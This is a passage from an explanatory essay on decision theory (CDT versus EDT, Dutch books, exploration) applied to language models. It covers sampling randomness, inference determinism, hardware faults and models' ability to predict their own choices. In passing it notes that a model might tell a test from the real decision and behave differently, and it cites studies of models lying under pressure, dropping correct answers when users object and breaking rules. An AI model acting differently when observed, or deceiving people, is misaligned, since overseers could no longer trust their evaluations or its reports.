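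A reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better, depending on what it expects at the start. Suppose it explores in 2% of rounds by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, then in a typical 100 rounds it crosses 98 times deliberately and once at random. Its crossings earn about 9.8 on average, so it keeps crossing. If it starts out expecting crossing to go badly, it crosses only at random and gets −10 each time, so it never learns to cross deliberately. Both patterns persist however rare exploration becomes.

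Demski sees nothing wrong with how the pessimistic learner responds, since it is reasonable to avoid something that has hurt you every time. He is troubled by the agent that becomes certain of an explosion whatever it believed at the start. Its designer can't fix this by removing the chicken rule, because that would expose the agent to the spurious proofs the rule was meant to block, which are much more common. Demski allows that the troll bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that get it wrong.

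### Dutch books against CDT

Noise can also help an argument against CDT. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs one from the difference between the values CDT and EDT give the same action. While choosing, a CDT agent judges any bet attached to its options by causal expectations. Before and after the choice, it bets according to its ordinary credences, including conditional ones.

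Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor can illustrate the idea. Suppose the agent's credence that it will take one box is 0.5, so its credence that the million is there is also 0.5. A bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that wins $5 if the agent takes one box and finds the million, and loses $5 if it takes one box and finds nothing. The ticket is void if the agent takes both boxes.

Before choosing: 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) = $2

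While considering one box: 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = $0

While considering both boxes: $0

The agent buys the ticket for $1. While it is choosing, the ticket seems worthless to it whichever option it considers, so CDT recommends selling the ticket back for 50 cents. The agent loses 50 cents whatever it does, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will choose.

An agent that foresees the sale could refuse to buy the ticket. *Dutch-Booking CDT* avoids this reply with a version of the Death story in which the man is certain to find Death in whichever city he chooses. While choosing, he thinks he has a 50% chance of escaping, because he can't affect where Death already is. He can therefore pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if he survives, which CDT values at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once he has acted, he knows he won't survive, so he accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he does. The payments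 of 3 cancel out, leaving him with a certain loss of 0.5. The bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not the man took the first, so foreseeing it gives him no reason to refuse the first bet.

The argument works only for actions that have a positive probability, and the possible loss shrinks in proportion to that probability. An agent certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would pay nothing for a ticket that is void unless it takes only one box. A causal decision theorist can therefore answer the argument by saying that agents who follow CDT know what they will do. But this answer isn't easily available to someone who has defended CDT by insisting that every agent has some chance of acting otherwise.

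Here too, it matters whether the predictor can foresee the noise. If the agent would take one box only because of a random event the predictor couldn't foresee, taking one box is no evidence that the million is there. EDT and CDT then give one-boxing the same value, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

A commenter on Demski's post objected with a version of the damaged circuit. Going left is worth 0, going right loses 10, and being hit by a cosmic ray loses another 1,000. Almost nothing but a cosmic ray would make the agent go right. The commenter's bookmaker sells the agent, for 1, a bet that pays 12 if it goes right unharmed. But with the bet, an undamaged agent nets 1 by going right (12 − 10 − 1), so it goes right deliberately. Going right is then no longer a sign of damage, and the difference between CDT and EDT disappears.

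Demski replied that the bookmaker should keep the bets too small to affect the choice. Suppose the cosmic ray has a probability of one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if the ray strikes and the agent goes right. The ticket is worth about two millionths. When the agent chooses to go left, the ticket seems worthless, so the agent sells it for a tenth of a millionth, losing nine tenths of a millionth overall.

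This reply is less convincing than the original argument, because the ticket pays only when a fault overrides the agent's choice. If the fault also prevents the sale, the agent still has the ticket in the one case where it pays, so it isn't certain to lose money. If the sale goes through before the fault, an agent that evaluates its decisions should allow for a possible fault when it decides to go left. The ticket is still worth about two millionths to the agent, so under CDT the agent shouldn't sell.

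Other Dutch books don't rely on malfunctions. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how often someone wakes up without remembering earlier awakenings. Combined with a 2004 argument by Christopher Hitchcock, it implies that a CDT agent can be sure to lose money whether its credence in heads is a third or a half. According to the paper, this happens because CDT gives weight to outcomes the agent knows to be impossible. The same thing goes wrong in Ahmed's deterministic bet.

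Dutch books don't settle the debate between CDT and EDT. Demski points out that both theories can lead agents to make plans they later abandon, and he is unsure how much special weight to give a guaranteed loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT* concludes only that any good account of what would happen if an agent acted differently should agree with the agent's conditional expectations, at least for actions it might take.

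### Whether good decisions should need exploration

In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader called exploration "a hack" and argued that a correct decision theory shouldn't need trembling hands. Another asked why, then, nearly all programs for problems like the one with the levers rely on it. The reply was that those problems have many rounds, so a program can learn from a poor choice now and choose better later. A single choice between $5 and $10 has no later rounds, so the only use of exploring is to make a value well defined. The post's author agreed that exploration was a hack but was happy to rely on it for now.

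Exploring also means sometimes taking bad actions. An agent that chooses between the two bills at random in 2% of cases loses an average of 5 cents per choice, which hardly matters. But a self-driving car that tried every available action would sometimes steer into a wall. Exploring less often reduces the average damage per trip, but the agent also learns more slowly, and some actions do irreversible harm the first time.

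The reader who called exploration a hack preferred to use the uncertainty an agent already has. Until the agent finishes thinking, it may still find a good argument for any of its options, so it can't be sure what it will do. This uncertainty requires neither random actions nor physical chance. However, it doesn't guarantee that the agent's conditional expectations are sensible, and it may not last long enough to help with a choice as easy as the five-and-ten problem.

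## AI systems that act almost deterministically

Developers already add randomness to language models, mainly to vary the text rather than to help a model evaluate actions it would otherwise never take. This randomness helps with the determinism puzzles only if it changes a model's decisions, not just its wording, and only if a predictor can't foresee it.

### How a model produces an action

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token's score is z, and the sum runs over all the tokens:

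probability of the token = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that developers or users choose. Suppose a model has to write "left" or "right", and its score for "right" is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1, it writes "right" about 88% of the time. At 0.2, it does so about 99.995% of the time, and at 0 the software takes the token with the highest score. When a model works as an agent, it writes commands in the same way, and other software carries them out.

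The software draws each token using a seeded pseudo-random generator. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe sampling as a deterministic function of the scores and the generator's state. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a program for running language models that lets users set a seed for each request, so a model can repeat its output exactly even at a high temperature.

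So the 12% probability of "left" at a temperature of 1 need not be an objective chance. If the seed came from a chancy physical process, "left" had some chance before the computer drew the seed. Once the seed is drawn, it and the scores determine which word appears. Billy could then offer the model a bet on what was in the computer's memory just before it answered, and the bet would work like Ahmed's bet under determinism.

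### Variation without random sampling

A model at temperature 0 should always give the same answer to the same question, but it often doesn't. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1 but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number.

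The order of addition depends on how many requests a server is processing together. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a busier server can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. Many engineers thought the order varied because a graphics processor has many cores, which finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation. A graphics processor that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

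In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. The researchers next changed the software so that it added numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it was handling, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

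Such a system can give different outputs for the same request because its output also depends on other users' requests. Engineers call it "nondeterministic" for this reason, but those other requests are part of the past, and the server's operator can record them. The variation seems random only to someone who doesn't know the other requests, so it isn't evidence of physical indeterminism.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows how little someone needs to know to predict an AI model's output exactly. Two runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when they used the same model of processor, software, number format and batch size, and divided the work between processors in the same way. The results did not depend on which individual processor ran the calculation or what the other requests in the batch contained. The exception was a few routines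 for compressed models, in which separate parts of the processor add to the same total in an order that can vary. That order depends on details such as the processor's temperature and the contents of its memory cache, and whether those details are a matter of chance depends on the physics. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary computer and predicts every bit of the results from several kinds of graphics processor.

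Fully reproducible systems are hard to build. Qin and colleagues tested the "deterministic" settings of two widely used programs, and with one small model, Gemma3-4B, every setting gave mismatched scores in some conditions. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they supported it with machine-checked proofs. *BlockLock* (2026) gets identical outputs by keeping the shape of the batch fixed. *CoRun* (2026) also controls the shapes of the calculations, and processes 15% to 324% more text in a given time than the method that makes every operation independent of batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that engineers may have used deterministic settings mostly for debugging and verification because those settings are slower.

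### Hardware faults

A hardware fault could change a model's action even if the software were perfectly reproducible. The most relevant kind is silent data corruption, in which a processor gives a wrong result without reporting an error.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis by Meta that found this problem in about one in 1,000 of its machines. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 processors, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figures imply one interruption per 144,000 processor-days, or roughly one every 390 years per processor. At that rate, a decision that occupies eight processors for ten seconds has about a one in 160 million chance of such a fault.

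The true rate is probably higher, since errors that nobody noticed didn't interrupt anything and so weren't counted. Faults also cluster in defective machines, so the average is too high for most machines and far too low for a few. But even if the rate were 1,000 times higher, a model's action would still be about 99.999% predictable.

Faults also tend to change more than the single bit that flips in the usual cosmic-ray stories. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor and found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Other errors replaced a result with zero, infinity or an invalid number. An agent that could act differently only after a fault like this would be in the same position as the agent with the damaged circuit.

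### Changes of wording and changes of decision

Hardware faults are negligible for most purposes, but sampling isn't. The noise reply is right that people often run language models with a lot of randomness. But the 80 Feynman texts are poor evidence about decisions. The two versions of the sentence are compatible, because Queens is part of New York City.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) separates these kinds of variation for AI agents. "Trajectory consistency" measures how similar an agent's steps are each time it does a task, and "outcome consistency" measures how consistently it succeeds or fails. An agent that succeeds in a proportion p of its runs has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.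 Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability overall.

Two responses can also have similar wording but reach different decisions. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts how often a model reverses its conclusion in repeated trials, instead of comparing the texts.

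Some models give very consistent answers across repeated runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to predict people's survey answers from descriptions of those people, repeating each prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey and 0.77 on the other.

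Systems built to return a choice and a probability, without writing out an answer, are also consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) put 50 questions to five of these "decision models" twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question and the fifth did so in 96% of cases, although their probabilities often shifted slightly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 13 models three times on about 1,270 questions. The least consistent model chose the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% of questions, and several did so on every question.

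Other results are more favourable to the noise reply. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models judge which of two answers was better, at a temperature of 1, and found that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model's decision whether to comply changed at least once for 32% of the requests, and changes became more common as the temperature rose.

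Decisions can vary even at temperature 0. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro screened each of 43 home videos for autism three times. Its label changed for 16.3% to 37.2% of the videos, depending on the task setup. One likely reason is that such models write a long chain of reasoning before they decide, so a change in one early token can affect the result.

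The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* never changed their verdict on many of the tasks, but on others their verdicts were close to random, a difference the averages hide. Randomness changes a decision mostly when the options are nearly tied. A model choosing between $5 and $10 is unlikely to rate them almost equally, so sampling adds the least noise where EDT most needs a non-zero probability.

### Comparing the rates with the thresholds

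For Ahmed's original bet on the past, EDT and CDT give different advice only if the past state matches the action more than about 91% of the time. For Newcomb's problem, the threshold is 50.05%.

To compare these with the measurements, suppose a predictor runs a copy of the model once, using a different seed, and predicts that the model will do the same. Suppose also that the model takes its usual option with probability p, but has no idea which of the two options is its usual one. The runs match if both produce the usual option or both produce the other one, so the reliability is

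r = p² + (1 − p)²

This is also the proportion of pairs of runs that agree, which several of the experiments measured. In the video experiment, one run disagreed with the other two whenever the label changed, so two of the three pairs differed.

| Decisions | Pairs of runs that agree | Above 91%? | Above 50.05%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models, 50 comparisons | 96% to 100% | yes | yes |
| Decision models, medical questions | at least 92% | yes | yes |
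| Model judges at temperature 1 | about 86% | no | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on home videos, temperature 0 | about 75% to 89% | no | yes |

These are averages over ordinary tasks, and a particular model's answer to Newcomb's problem could be more or less stable. But this hardly matters, because the thresholds are so far apart. A single rerun is more than 91% reliable only if the model takes its usual option more than 95.2% of the time, whereas 51.6% is enough for reliability above 50.05%.

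Sampling noise can therefore end the conflict at Ahmed's original stakes, and it probably does in some deployed models. Billy can restore the conflict by offering different stakes. With 86% agreement, for example, the theories still conflict over any bet whose larger prize is less than about six times the smaller one. None of these models is nearly random enough to avoid Newcomb's problem.

Random sampling can resolve the conflict between EDT and CDT if the model knows its own tendencies and the predictor doesn't have the seed. Suppose the model knows that it takes one box in 90% of runs, and the predictor runs a copy with an independent seed. The copy has a 90% probability of taking one box whatever the model does this time, so the model's choice is no evidence about the prediction. EDT then agrees with CDT that the model should take both boxes.

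### Predicting a program by running it

A predictor can often get the seed. A developer has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can save the conversation, the settings and the state of the random generator. The developer can then restart the model from just before a decision as many times as they like. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, and so can another program. If everything matches, r is close to 1 however high the temperature is.

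In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that somebody could stage Newcomb's problem with existing methods by looking for statistical patterns in facts such as people's age, education and birthplace. These predictions would be far from perfect but could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is far beyond current technology, but a predictor can do the equivalent for a language model by running the program again.

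Predicting by category can look misleadingly accurate. If 990 people in 1,000 take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Neither theory would then recommend taking one box, because the opaque box is always empty. Neal therefore requires the prediction to be equally reliable for both choices. A predictor that runs an exact copy of the AI system meets this requirement, because it is right whichever choice the copy makes.

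An agent may also know something about itself that the predictor doesn't. Suppose a predictor expects economists to take both boxes, and one economist has recently become convinced by the argument for taking only one. She has reason to think the prediction is unreliable in her case. A copied program has no such private information, because the copy remembers the same things and works out the same things while deliberating, including any decision to surprise the predictor.

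A copy can fail to predict what an agent will do. An agent that searches the web, reads the clock or talks to people may receive different information than its copy does. A model might also be able to tell a test from the real decision and behave differently in each. A predictor that can't reproduce the inputs has to estimate what the model would do across many similar cases, which is closer to predicting by category.

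Neal argues that simulation also changes what CDT recommends. If an accurate simulation of a person is conscious, someone who faces the boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. Suppose they think each is equally likely and care only about what the real participant wins. Taking one box causes the million to be in the real box if they are the simulation, and gives up $1,000 if they are the real participant. Even under CDT, taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. A model that can't distinguish a rerun from the real decision could reason in the same way, whether or not it is conscious, if its goals include what the other run receives.

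Neal argues that if the predictor bases its prediction on several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best to choose at random. Suppose the predictor runs 100 copies of a model with different seeds and puts $1 million in the opaque box if most of them take only that box. A model that takes one box 70% of the time will almost certainly find the million there, and in the 30% of cases where it takes both boxes, it will also collect the extra $1,000. On average it earns over $250 more than a model that always takes one box. Randomness helps the model earn more in a Newcomb problem here, but this doesn't show that the problem can't arise.

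### What models can predict about themselves

Experiments can test whether models have the self-knowledge that would make their choices uninformative. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would give an even or an odd number if asked to continue a certain sequence. The researchers then gave the models the prompts separately, at temperature 0, and compared their responses with the predictions.

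The models were poor at predicting their own behaviour at first. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions of itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. This advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models were still poor at predicting features of longer outputs such as stories, and the training didn't make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

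Later work has questioned whether this is special access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which models were better at predicting other models that resembled them, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly assigned priorities. The models' reports of those priorities correlated with their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. However, training may have stored the priorities as facts the models could look up, without giving them any view of their own decision-making.

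Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge across a wider range of behaviour. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules. They then tried to predict how these rates varied from one situation to another:

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
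|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

A developer with records of other models could predict a model's behaviour considerably better than the model could itself. Giving a model its own record raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. Training a model on its own behaviour helped with narrow questions but also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

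Some models also predicted that they would never do things they sometimes did. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. A stated figure may not be a credence, but an EDT agent with zero credence that it would abandon a correct answer could not evaluate doing so, even though it sometimes does.

Given these results, current models probably don't know their own tendencies well enough for sampling noise to make their choices differ from a good prediction.

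### Choices between similar models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they have evidence that another player decides as they do. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, which corresponds to confessing in the prison version. With a similarity score, the models divided:

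- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a similarity of 80%, and not at all at 100%.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. Some treated the other player as a separate agent whose choice they couldn't affect, as CDT does, and defected even against a perfect match. Others treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume what the other player would do otherwise, which was usually to defect.

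That assumption makes cooperation easier to justify. In the prison version, let b be the similarity. If a player whose choice doesn't match always confesses, the expected sentence is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 8 years for staying silent and 5 years for confessing, so silence is better when b is above about 43%. If a player whose choice doesn't match does the opposite, as in the usual calculation for EDT, the expected sentence for confessing falls to 5b years, and silence is better only when b is above about 67%.

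Some of the cooperation did not come from careful reasoning about evidence. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarity.

Answers to questions about decision theory can be just as hard to interpret. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour EDT. A comment on the forum post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example of a question that may not measure that preference. The question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that training will make a program behave more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist. Opus 4.7 answered "No" in all four runs. In the test, "No" counts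 as the answer favouring CDT, but someone could give it without accepting CDT.

Researchers can also design a program for such problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning agent that judges each policy by its worst result under a set of hypotheses. In some of these hypotheses, the environment can respond to the policy itself. The agent learned the most profitable strategy in Newcomb's problem. The paper compares it with ordinary learning methods, which assume that the environment responds only to individual actions.

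In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, randomness did little to reduce the disagreement between the theories. At a similarity of 100%, six models cooperated in all ten samples and GPT-5.4 mini defected in all ten. Ten samples can't establish near-determinism, since a model with only a 75% chance of cooperating each time would still cooperate in all ten about 6% of the time. But even 75% consistency would be far more than Newcomb's problem requires.
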